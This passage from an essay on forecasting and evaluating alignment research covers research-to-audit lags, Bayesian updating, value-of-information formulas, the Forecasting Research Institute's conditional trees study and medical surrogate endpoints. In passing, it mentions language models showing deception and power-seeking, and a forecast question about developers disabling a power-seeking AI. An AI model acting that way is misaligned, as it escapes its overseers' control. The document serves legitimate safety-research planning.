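That December, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) introduced a version that averages activations over a set of target texts and subtracts the average over a sample of training data. In September 2025, Anthropic included mechanistic interpretability in its reported evaluations for the first time, in the system card for Sonnet 4.5. The tools included four vectors made from contrasting prompts, much like Turner and colleagues' vectors.

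The lag from first paper to audit was therefore 40 months counting from May 2022, or 25 months counting from August 2023. Turner and colleagues also name a forerunner from 2020, which would make the lag about five years. The engineering was still incomplete at the time of the audit. Anthropic's team set the steering strength by trial and error, and wrote that more systematic methods would be important for confidence in such experiments.

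A second method in the same system card came into use much faster. In 2025, Aranguri and McGrath, at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a technique that exaggerates the differences between two models' predictions of the next word, which makes rare changes in behaviour easier to see. Anthropic used it later that year to compare Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier model and with an earlier stage of its own training. The delay was under nine months, perhaps because the technique needs only the outputs of two models that the developer already has.

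The invented team's estimate of eighteen months from prototype to audit falls between these cases but may still be optimistic. Both methods succeeded, and one of Turner's co-authors listed Anthropic as an affiliation, which may have helped. Both lags also end at the audit, before any effect on users.

### What it means when nothing has happened yet

Suppose a funder gives a line of research a 0.4 chance of being productive. If it is productive, the time to the first sign follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 18 months, which means that the chance of a sign in the next month is always the same, however long the funder has already waited. An unproductive line never gives a sign. After t months of silence, Bayes' rule gives

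P(productive if no sign by t) = 0.4 × e^(−t/18) / (0.4 × e^(−t/18) + 0.6)

The second column below uses this formula, and the third replaces 18 with 60.

| Months of silence | Mean of 18 months | Mean of 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.255 | 0.35 |
| 24 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

A year without signs of progress is strong evidence against a line of research that should have shown some by then, but very weak evidence against a slow one. The team therefore has to state the expected lag in advance. If it promises a sign within about 18 months and then says at month 24 that such work really takes five years, the line's estimated chance of success rises from 0.15 to 0.31 without any new evidence. The team could extend the lag again at month 36, so a lack of visible progress would never count as failure.

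The team may be sincere, because under an exponential distribution, a productive line of research that has shown nothing for two years still has an expected wait of 18 months, the same as at the start. But two years without results have lowered the chance that the line is productive at all.

A funder who is unsure about the lag can include that uncertainty in the forecast from the start. With equal weight on mean lags of 18 and 60 months, the chance that the line is productive is 0.24 after 24 months with no visible effect. If it is productive, the chance that it is a slow one has risen from 0.5 to 0.72. "It is taking longer than we thought" can therefore be a reasonable conclusion, but the funder can work out how much allowance to make only if the original forecast included the longer lag.

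The exponential distribution also overstates the chance of early results, because it allows a sign in the first week. If no sign can appear for the first six months and the mean stays at 18 months, 12 months without a sign leaves a chance of 0.29 instead of 0.255, but 24 months without one leaves 0.13 instead of 0.15.

A lack of published results may be a worse sign than these figures suggest, because people take longer to publish disappointing ones. Morris and colleagues cite a review in which clinical trials with null or negative findings took on average just over a year longer to appear than trials with positive findings.

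Most promising laboratory results in medicine never reach patients. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) found that only 5% of therapies tested in animals gained regulatory approval for use in humans (*Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*). *Animal to human translation* cites an analysis of 101 articles that reported promising treatments based on animal data. Researchers tested 16 of the treatments in clinical trials, and 12 of those had a positive result. The same review cautions that ten years may be too short to judge whether animal research has led to anything useful. But a funder who therefore gives every project without visible results ten more years will mostly fund failures.

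A lack of adoption may also mean that potential users have considered the research and decided against using it. *Surgical implementation gap*, a study of surgical trials in England, reports that surgeons and official committees had considered the evidence they did not act on, and often had plausible reasons. A developer that is not using the auditing tool may have tried it and found it too slow. The funder can ask, and will learn more from the answer than from waiting another six months.

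### Whether the payoff comes before a deadline

A safety method can also arrive too late, for instance after developers have already released the systems it was meant to make safer. Suppose the lag and the time to this deadline are independent and exponential, with means of 3 and 4 years. In any short period, the research has a chance of paying off proportional to 1/3 and the deadline has a chance of arriving proportional to 1/4. The chance that the payoff comes first is

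(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

If the lag is exactly three years, the chance falls to 0.47. The chance is higher with an exponential lag because that allows some very quick successes, which are unlikely for a project that has to get through five stages.

The deadline is very uncertain. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 as the date for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Neither event is necessarily the deadline for an auditing tool, but the dates illustrate the range. If each date is a median and the exponential model runs from October 2026, a project with a mean lag of three years has a 0.47 probability of taking effect before the deadline using the 2028 date, and 0.74 using the 2032 date. A median twenty years away gives 0.91.

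These probabilities differ by a factor of about two, far less than the factor of 70 from the two links involving developers in the previous section. So the funder of a three-year project would usually learn more by talking to a developer than by refining a forecast of AI progress. For a programme with a mean lag of ten years, the probabilities for the same three dates are 0.21, 0.46 and 0.74, so the forecast matters more.

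The lag and the deadline are probably linked, because better AI systems would bring the deadline closer and also speed up research. In the project by Chen and colleagues described earlier, AI agents could propose and test a training method in little more than half an hour. But AI assistance may shorten only some parts of the lag. It should help most with discovery and engineering, and it can make replication easier, although AI systems from the same family may repeat each other's mistakes. Effects on users must wait for adoption, which also depends on release schedules and on people's willingness to trust an unfamiliar tool.

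In the invented schedule, discovery, replication and engineering take 18 of the 36 months. If AI assistance makes them five times as fast, the total falls to about 22 months. With the deadline still four years away on average, the chance of success rises from 0.57 to 0.69. But if the same progress in AI halves the time to the deadline, the chance falls to 0.53, slightly worse than without assistance. With the deadline halved, even research that took no time would only bring the chance back to 0.57, because adoption and effect would still take 18 months.

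The later parts of the delay can also shrink when people want the result badly enough. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how a typical lag of 17 years could become 17 months. Most alignment methods, though, don't have users waiting for them as a pandemic vaccine does. Haste also has risks, and Thomson and colleagues give the example of ivermectin, which people used against COVID-19 without mature evidence that it worked.

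### The research discount rate

In the Center for AI Safety's model, which counts quality-adjusted research years, the default assumption is that research becomes 20% less valuable with each year of delay. Over eight years, roughly the time it takes a third-year undergraduate to finish a doctorate, its value falls to 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of its present value, so one research year now is worth about six then. At this rate, even an endless career starting today would be worth only five years of present work.

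The modellers argue for a positive rate mainly because new research fields often grow exponentially at first. Someone who joins a field of three people can influence its direction far more than someone who joins a field of 300. They suggest that mechanistic interpretability might now have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. They also consider a rate of 30% plausible, and note that an earlier arrival of advanced AI would be another reason to favour work done now.

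The opposite view is that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts, which will only be available later. Someone who values research 20% more for each year it is delayed would consider a year of work now equal to 0.23 years of work done eight years from now. The modellers reply that language models already show forms of deception and power-seeking, so people can study these problems now.

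Both arguments can be right about different work, and a single rate for the whole field hides this difference. The case for starting early is strongest for training people and opening up neglected topics, because the benefits can compound. Waiting is easier to justify when the research needs a behaviour that current models barely show. For example, studying how evaluation awareness distorts tests would have been difficult before models could recognise a test.

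A discount rate can also count a deadline twice. If the time until the deadline is exponentially distributed with a mean of four years, research that starts a year later has a 22% lower chance of paying off in time. That is more than the model's default discount rate, even before any allowance for the growth of the field. A funder whose forecast already includes a deadline should leave it out of the discount rate.

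### Evidence that goes out of date

Results can also lose their value before anyone uses them. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* cites an analysis of 100 medical reviews, which estimated that the clinical conclusions of half would need to change within 5.5 years. For 7% of the reviews, research that changed the conclusions had come out before the review was published. Conclusions don't last as long in fast-moving fields. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* gives a median lifespan of 739 days, or about two years, for 1,182 recommendations that guideline writers continually reassessed.

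AI models change faster than patients do. If findings about models also had a two-year half-life and took exactly three years to reach an auditor, about 35% would still hold when they arrived. This loss is in addition to the risk of missing the deadline.

Some parts of a result last longer than others. A steering vector is specific to the model whose activations produced it, but the method of contrasting two prompts can be tried on the next model in an afternoon. A claim about how well the method works lasts longer than the vector but not as long as the method. Before using an SAE trained on one snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 to compare stages of training, Anthropic made a small check of whether its performance carried over, and confirmed that it reconstructed the activations of other snapshots about equally well. A new generation of models is a much bigger change and needs a new test.

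Individual benchmarks can also go out of date much sooner than research on benchmarks, which the Center for AI Safety's modellers argue should survive a change in the design of AI systems. On Anthropic's test of single harmful requests, Sonnet 4.5 gave a harmless response 99.29% of the time, compared with 98.22% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic noted that such tests were becoming saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that further improvement barely shows. The tests can still detect when a model has become worse.

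People who rely on old evidence may not notice its age. *Quantifying the Age of Evidence* (Caiado Ferreira and Prasad, 2026) found that the trials behind current reviews of statins, a type of heart drug, had enrolled patients as far back as 1988, and that reviews do not usually report this. The invented team should record which models it tested and when, and set aside money to repeat its main test on each new generation. If the tool found nine out of ten planted faults in last year's models but only five out of ten in this year's, the funder would need to know that before paying for the engineering.

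## Ranking indicators by how much they would change a forecast

The invented team could track dozens of indicators but has time to measure only a few. An indicator is worth watching only if its result is uncertain and would change the forecast. Suppose the team is 95% sure that a conference will accept its paper. Acceptance would raise the estimated chance of averting harm only from 0.014 to 0.0145. Rejection would lower it to 0.0045, but is unlikely. The paper may have an even chance of passing fifty citations, but the team would learn little from tracking them if the forecast would be 0.0145 if it passes fifty and 0.0135 if it doesn't.

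### A formula for informativeness

The value of information combines both conditions in one number. Let U be the event that the tool averts harm, and C the event that the indicator comes out positive. The quadratic form is

VOI = P(C) × (P(U if C) − P(U))² + P(not C) × (P(U if not C) − P(U))²

The VOI is the squared change in the forecast, averaged over the possible results. The squares come from a common way of scoring forecasts, in which the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The VOI equals the average fall in that penalty from learning C. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) gives a general version of this result and adds that it covers only information about an outcome, not actions that change the outcome. If a test also helps the team improve the tool, the VOI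 doesn't include that benefit.

Someone who forecasts p and learns nothing more has an expected penalty of p(1 − p). Knowing the outcome in advance would remove all of it, so p(1 − p) is the maximum VOI, and dividing an indicator's VOI by it gives the indicator's share of that maximum. In the running example, the maximum is 0.014 × 0.986 = 0.0138.

L1, whether the tool works on model organisms, has a probability of 0.5 and moves the forecast to 0.024 or 0.004. Both changes are 0.01, so the VOI is 0.0001, or about 0.7% of the maximum. L2, whether it works on naturally arising faults, has a probability of 0.175 and moves the forecast to 0.08 or zero:

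0.175 × 0.066² + 0.825 × 0.014² = 0.00092

That is about 6.7% of the maximum, nine times as much as L1, even though L1 is more uncertain. L2 still leaves most of the uncertainty, because developers may not use the tool or may use it without preventing any harm. Learning whether any developer had used a working tool in time would give 19% of the maximum.

These shares can't be added across indicators. Once the team knows L2, the forecast is either 0.08 or zero regardless of what happened on model organisms, so also learning L1 doesn't change it. The share for both results together is therefore 6.7%, not the 7.4% you get by adding them.

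### An early weak result or a late strong one

Suppose the team will know L1 after 6 months and L2 after 24. L1 matters mainly because the funder decides at month 12, when L2 will still be unknown. If information lost value at a steady rate, that alone would rank L1 above L2 only if the value halved in about five and a half months or less, and few funders are that impatient.

To put a value on this, suppose that the tool achieves nothing without a second year of work, and that the funder values the cost of that year the same as a 0.005 chance of averting the harm. With a forecast of 0.014, the funder would continue. If L1 fails, the forecast drops to 0.004 and the funder should stop, saving 0.005 and giving up 0.004, for a net gain of 0.001. L1 fails half the time, so knowing its result is worth 0.0005 on average, a tenth of the second year's cost. Knowing L2 at the review would be worth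 about eight times as much, because it would save the whole cost 82.5% of the time. Knowing L2 at month 24 saves none of that money, though it can still guide the next grant.

If the second year cost only 0.003, L1 would move the forecast just as far, but the funder would continue either way, so the result would be worthless for this decision. The VOI formula doesn't show this because it measures only how much a belief changes and doesn't include the point at which the funder would act differently.

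The team could also try to learn about L2 sooner by running a rough pilot on natural faults before month 12. Suppose the pilot gives a good result 70% of the time if the tool works on such faults, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A good result raises the forecast to 0.034 and a bad one lowers it to 0.006, which gives 1.2% of the maximum, more than L1. If continuing costs 0.005, the pilot alone still wouldn't change the decision, because even the lower forecast justifies continuing. The pilot matters most if L1 has already failed, because a good result would then raise the forecast from 0.004 to 0.012, enough to justify continuing.

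### The conditional trees study

All of these figures depend on a chain that the team made up. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to rank indicators using other people's beliefs. Their final question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a population below 5,000.

The team held interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record on short-term forecasts. Each interviewee gave a probability for extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. By default they worked through three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event makes the next one more or less likely. The team offered $1,000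 for ideas that led to the best questions.

Question writers then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions with criteria for settling them. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of extinction below 1%, rated the questions, spending about a minute on each. Seven or eight of them later rated each of 13 questions from the set again, spending about 20 minutes per question, along with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Separately, eleven experts who were worried about extinction rated a few questions each.

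Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = .10). Nine of the thirteen interview questions scored higher than every popular question.

The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions, because most of the thirteen had already done well in an earlier round of ratings, partly from the same superforecasters, while the popular questions were selected only for attracting many users. People on forecasting sites often choose questions because the answer matters in itself or the question is fun. The result is good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to informativeness, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the interviews and how much from filtering by the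 earlier ratings.

### A formula that treats small probabilities differently

McCaslin and colleagues did not use squared changes. Their Appendix 4 measures the distance between the old and new forecasts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and averages it over the two results:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

For a yes-or-no question with old forecast p and new forecast q,

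KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The maximum is the entropy of U, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), instead of p(1 − p). The logarithms make ratios matter. The forecast falls by a factor of 3.5 when L1 fails and rises by a factor of only 1.7 when it succeeds. Both changes are 0.01, so the quadratic formula counts them equally, but the logarithmic formula gives more weight to the fall.

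| Indicator in the running example | Chance of a positive result | Forecast if positive | Forecast if negative | Quadratic share | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference accepts the paper | 0.95 | 0.0145 | 0.0045 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| L1: tool works on model organisms | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Rough pilot on natural faults | 0.29 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Developer soon reports a serious fault that the tool found | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.013 | 3.4% | 4.0% |
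| L2: tool works on natural faults | 0.175 | 0.08 | 0 | 6.7% | 34% |

L2 ranks first under both formulas, but the developer's report ranks above L1 under the quadratic formula and below it under the logarithmic one. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding informative questions, warns that measures of information can disagree in this way. The quadratic formula is the more natural choice for a funder who values a project in proportion to its chance of averting harm. The logarithmic one suits someone who cares a lot about whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. Percentages from the two formulas are not comparable with each other.

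### What the study found about alignment indicators

The table below gives average shares of the maximum under the logarithmic formula. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system with broad human-level abilities.

| Question and year | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not reduce the risk (2050) | 6.34% | Not asked |
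| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel or other basics (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI spending is very high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention (2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved superalignment (2027) | 0.28% | Not asked |

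Fifteen of the 21 experts interviewed named signs directly related to alignment among the best warnings. The experts who later rated questions found the absence of an aligned AGI most informative, while the superforecasters learned little from it and more from concrete harm.

The superalignment question was whether OpenAI would announce by the end of June 2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people. It was the most informative of the popular questions, but its score was less than a twentieth of the top question's 6.34%. The low score doesn't mean that progress in alignment is uninformative, because an announcement is a developer's claim about its own work, and the score comes entirely from people who already thought extinction very unlikely.

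The study is even less useful for interpretability. One of the 75 questions, for 2027, was whether researchers could meaningfully interpret the largest public language models, which a panel of experts could help to settle, but it never reached the slower round. Colleagues standing in for the experts helped choose that round's questions, and they predicted the experts' ratings poorly. A question picked at random from the bottom half of the filtering scores ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions, so the filtering probably discarded other good ones.

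The experts would also have to wait longer for useful evidence. Their questions for 2050 and later averaged 5.9% of the maximum, against 0.63% for 2030 (p = .043). The superforecasters' averages hardly differed, at 1.5% and 1.2%. Someone with the experts' views therefore faces the same trade-off as the team's funder, but over decades, because the indicators that would change their forecast most arrive after many of the decisions they could inform.

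### Why reasonable people rank indicators differently

The two reviewers in the earlier section agreed on an overall probability of 0.014, but the formula shows that they need different evidence. For the first, who doubts that the tool will work on natural faults, learning whether it does would give 27% of the quadratic maximum, while learning whether the remaining steps would succeed would give only 3.7%. For the second, who doubts the remaining steps, the figures are 2.6% and 34%. Each reviewer's forecast would change most on learning about the part they doubt more, because success there would be the bigger surprise.

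The same event can move two people's forecasts in opposite directions. Experts who imagined a world without an aligned AGI in 2070 raised their risk estimates to about 1.5 times the starting level on average, while superforecasters lowered theirs to about 0.8 times. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed such a world would have no AGI at all. A reader of the institute's summary noted a similar problem with warning shots, which are incidents that reveal a danger before it becomes catastrophic. The reader was surprised that experts thought a warning shot would make extinction so much more likely, because it would suggest that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting.

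Discussion does not necessarily remove these differences. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people with opposing views work together for eight weeks. The questions that were most informative to the worried group tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while those most informative to the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. One of the best questions for 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. A funder who asks only alignment researchers which indicators matter may therefore choose evidence that does not persuade other people.

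### How far to trust such rankings

The conditional trees study is too small to support a detailed ranking. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither group showed a statistically significant difference in average score between any two questions. Single answers also had a large effect on the averages. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that people would lose access to money or voting, as described in one question, but would have raised their forecast of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, and without it the question's average would drop from 3.55% to about 0.5%.

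This is partly because the probabilities are very small. If the same person had put the event at 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the score would have been about 5%, and few people can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The choice of formula matters too, since the original answer would score only 4.9% under the quadratic one. The invented team's forecast of 0.014 is higher than most of the superforecasters', but its scores could change a lot for the same reason.

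Conditional judgements are also hard to make. Some forecasters at first gave contradictory answers, implying that extinction and a particular warning sign together were more likely than extinction alone. For the 2030 questions, scores from one-minute judgements barely correlated (0.03) with scores from the same people's 20-minute judgements two months later. Every superforecaster's quick answers gave zero value to a question on deep learning revenue, which ranked second among the 2030 questions in the slower round. For later dates the correlation was 0.99, but one person's extreme view put the top question far ahead in both rounds, and agreement on the other questions was much weaker.

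Nobody has yet checked whether people change their minds as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again once questions start to resolve in 2030. Forecasts can also change for reasons the questions don't cover. Between July 2023 and the following spring, two of the seven superforecasters who took a further survey raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. News or the exercise of thinking through scenarios may have caused this. The increases were larger than the changes most of the indicators were expected to produce.

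Later work has mostly tried to reduce the effort the process takes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses an AI agent to judge whether a question is good enough for a tournament. The agent checks that the answer is not almost certain, that more research would change the forecast, and that good forecasters could disagree. These conditions help to rule out questions like the one about the team's paper, but a question can meet them all and still have no bearing on the outcome a funder cares about. *CruxBench* similarly criticizes earlier work on generating questions for concentrating on whether the questions were valid.

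The invented team can use the method without the 24 interviews. It could ask several people, including a developer's auditor and someone who doubts the project, for the three numbers the formula needs: the chance of harm averted, the chance of a positive result, and the chance of harm averted given that result. The fourth number follows from these. The team should ask again a month later, before anyone has seen a result. If L2 ranks first for most of them both times, a pilot on natural faults is probably worth funding. If the order of L1 and the pilot keeps changing, the team should choose between them on cost and timing.

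## Testing whether an intermediate measure can stand in for the final outcome

An indicator can rank high on value of information and still provide little evidence of how much harm a method prevents. To estimate that effect without waiting to count the harm, a funder needs a surrogate, an intermediate measure that can stand in for the final outcome. Medical researchers have tested surrogates for decades, and some failed even though they correlated strongly with the final outcome.

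### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Fleming and DeMets (1996) report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that these irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well. Although nobody had yet checked whether fewer irregular beats meant fewer deaths, American regulators approved the drugs for patients with severe or life-threatening arrhythmias, and more than 200,000 people a year eventually took them.

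The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also reduce deaths after a heart attack. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 heart attack survivors with mild symptoms or none, who all tried the drugs first. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients were randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already improved the surrogate in everyone who entered the comparison. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), and the investigators stopped testing those two drugs. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Moricizine, the third drug in the trial, later turned out to raise the risk of death too.

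The original correlation was real, but it came from comparing people who happened to have more or fewer irregular beats. Doctors needed to know what happens when a drug changes the number of irregular beats. Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a surrogate can fail to show this. The alignment examples below are invented.

| How the surrogate fails | Possible case in alignment |
|---|---|
| It correlates with the outcome but is not among its causes | Careful developers produce both high honesty scores and safe models, so raising the score alone changes nothing |
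| The treatment changes only the part of the problem that the surrogate measures | A method stops a model lying, but most of the harm comes from reckless use of tools |
| The treatment helps in a way that the surrogate misses | A tool helps auditors explain a fault to developers, but the number of faults found stays the same |
| The treatment has unrelated side effects | A clean result leads a developer to drop another test |

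Fleming and DeMets consider side effects the most important of these, although they admit they can only speculate about why particular surrogates failed. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, in which cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall deaths by 1%. In a large Scandinavian trial of a newer drug, simvastatin, cholesterol fell by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Knowing only that a treatment lowered cholesterol was therefore not enough to predict its effect on total deaths.

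### Why a perfect correlation is not enough

A stronger correlation with the outcome would not necessarily have made these surrogates reliable. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) uses a simple graph to show that a surrogate can correlate perfectly with the outcome within each group, treated and untreated, and still give the wrong direction for the treatment's effect when the two groups are compared.

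One of its examples concerns adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. Suppose 40% of untreated people have adenomas and one in ten of those people gets cancer, a cancer rate of 4%. A drug prevents many harmless adenomas but makes dangerous ones more common. Among people who take it, 30% have adenomas, but one in five of those people gets cancer, so the rate is 6%. The surrogate has improved by a quarter, but the cancer rate has risen by half. These figures are invented, but a trial of the prostate drug finasteride showed a similar pattern. Men taking it were less likely to have prostate cancer but more likely to have the high-grade kind. A training method could likewise halve the number of faults in a model and leave it more dangerous, if the remaining faults were more serious than before.

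### The Prentice condition

The statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a much stricter requirement than correlation. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it should have no effect on the true outcome either, and the reverse, so that a test of one is a valid test of the other. To achieve this, he required the surrogate to capture everything about the treatment that matters for the outcome:

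λ(t | S(t), W) = λ(t | S(t))

Here λ is the rate at which the final event, such as death, occurs at time t among people who have not yet had it, S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to time t, and W is the treatment. The condition means that once you know the surrogate's history, also knowing who received the treatment doesn't help you predict the outcome. For an outcome Y that doesn't involve timing, the condition is P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S). The surrogate must also be related to the outcome, so λ(t | S(t)) must differ from λ(t).

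The arrhythmia drugs violated this condition. They suppressed irregular heartbeats but did not reduce deaths. Deaths would have fallen if fewer irregular beats meant a lower risk and those beats accounted for the drugs' whole effect on survival.

A surrogate meets the condition only for the treatments being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking history might work for comparing anti-smoking lessons, but not for judging a drug meant to prevent lung cancer in smokers. Similarly, nobody can certify a benchmark as a valid surrogate for every method that might raise its score. An honesty test, for example, might work for comparing two sets of training examples, but not for judging a method that trains the model on the test itself.

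The condition is also hard to check, as Molenberghs (2002) notes. Checking it requires a past study that recorded the treatment, the surrogate and the final outcome together, and a small study may still miss a violation.

Researchers disagree about when to use surrogates that haven't been validated. Fleming and DeMets would use them in mid-stage trials to decide whether a treatment is promising enough for a large trial that measures the real outcome. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* advises against basing conclusions on them, even in early trials, if high correlation is their only support. Fleming and DeMets's position suits a research funder better, provided the next test happens. A good result on model organisms can justify funding a pilot on natural faults, but it doesn't support any estimate of harm avoided.

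### Combining early measures into a surrogate index

A single measure will rarely capture a treatment's whole effect, but several together may come close. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for combining them into one prediction of the final outcome. The method needs two datasets.

| | Treatment W | Early measures S | Background X | Final outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
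| New experiment | Known | Known | Known | Not yet known |
| Older records | Not needed | Known | Known | Known |

The goal is the average effect τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E means an average and Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes that the same person would have with and without the treatment. If chance decides who receives it, the two groups are alike at the start, so

τ = E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0]

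Neither average is known yet. But each is also an average over people with different early measures and backgrounds. For the treated group,

E[Y | W = 1] = E[ E[Y | S, X, W = 1] | W = 1 ]

If the Prentice condition holds, the treatment makes no difference once S and X are known, so the inner average is just E[Y | S, X]. If early measures also relate to outcomes in the same way in both datasets, the older records can supply that average. This prediction of Y from S and X is the surrogate index, μ(S, X). The same steps work for the untreated group, which gives

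τ = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0]

A researcher uses the older records to build a model that predicts the later outcome, applies it to everyone in the new experiment, and compares the two groups' average predictions. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3. If, in the older records, each extra maths point goes with 0.4 percentage points more pupils finishing school, and each extra reading point with 0.6, the estimated effect on the share finishing school is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8 percentage points. The weights come from data instead of from someone's opinion about whether maths matters more than reading.

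### What can break the three assumptions

The derivation assumes unconfounded treatment, surrogacy and comparability. Treatment is unconfounded if, apart from the background factors in X, nothing that affects the outcome also influences who receives the treatment. Random assignment guarantees this, but a developer that tries a new safety method only on its best-behaved models violates the assumption.

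Surrogacy is the Prentice condition applied to all the early measures together. It fails if the treatment affects the outcome in a way the measures don't capture. Smaller classes, for example, may raise later earnings by improving social skills that tests don't measure. It also fails if something unmeasured affects both the early measures and the outcome.

Athey and colleagues give an advertising example that resembles the problem with safety tests. With informative adverts, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks look like a good surrogate for sales. But a clickbait advert attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, reduces the error this causes, because clickbait is less likely to raise both. They make the same argument about schools, where using several different tests makes it harder to teach to the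 test.

Comparability requires early measures to predict the final outcome in the new experiment the same way they did in the older records. It may fail because the people, period or place has changed. Athey and colleagues show that the resulting error tends to be small if the treatment barely changes the early measures. If a method raises a test score by a large amount, the estimate of its effect on the final outcome therefore depends heavily on the old relationship between scores and outcomes.

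Results about the final outcome can also fail to apply to other groups of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the arrhythmia trial's warning from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence.

Researchers cannot use the two datasets to test whether the assumptions hold, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome. They need cases in which they eventually observed both.

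### Predicting nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues found such a case in GAIN, a Californian programme of the late 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years (36 quarters), the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

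The researchers then set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to estimate them. They used data on 13,725 people at three other Californian sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted the nine-year average, without using data on who had been in the programme there. The table compares the resulting index with a simpler approach, which uses the average effect to date as the estimate of the nine-year effect.

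| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Index estimate | Standard error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points | 0.7 |

With six quarters of data, the index nearly matched the nine-year result, seven and a half years early. The simpler approach overestimated the effect because the programme's benefits faded, and it needed more than 25 quarters of data to come within two standard errors of that result. The index was also more precise than the full nine-year result because it excludes random variation in later employment that the early measures don't predict. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in standard errors, though the rounded figures above imply a larger one.

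This is a success, but the conditions were favourable. The first six quarters are part of the nine-year average and alone account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. Early and later employment are also the same kind of outcome, unlike a benchmark score and harm in use.

With six quarters of data, the researchers found no sign that the surrogacy assumption failed, but they rejected the comparability assumption. They could run these checks only because they had the nine-year results. If surrogacy is not assumed, the six-quarter data are consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. The accurate estimate therefore depended heavily on assumptions that nobody could have checked at the time.

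### The test on nine long-running trials

One good result may be luck. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the method on nine randomised trials in poorer countries, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. The programmes included cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. For each trial, they calculated the true long-term effect, then set aside the treated group's long-term outcomes and estimated the effect again from earlier surveys. They tried ten versions of the index, from a regression on one measure to machine learning methods, on 743 combinations of treatment, outcome and early measures.

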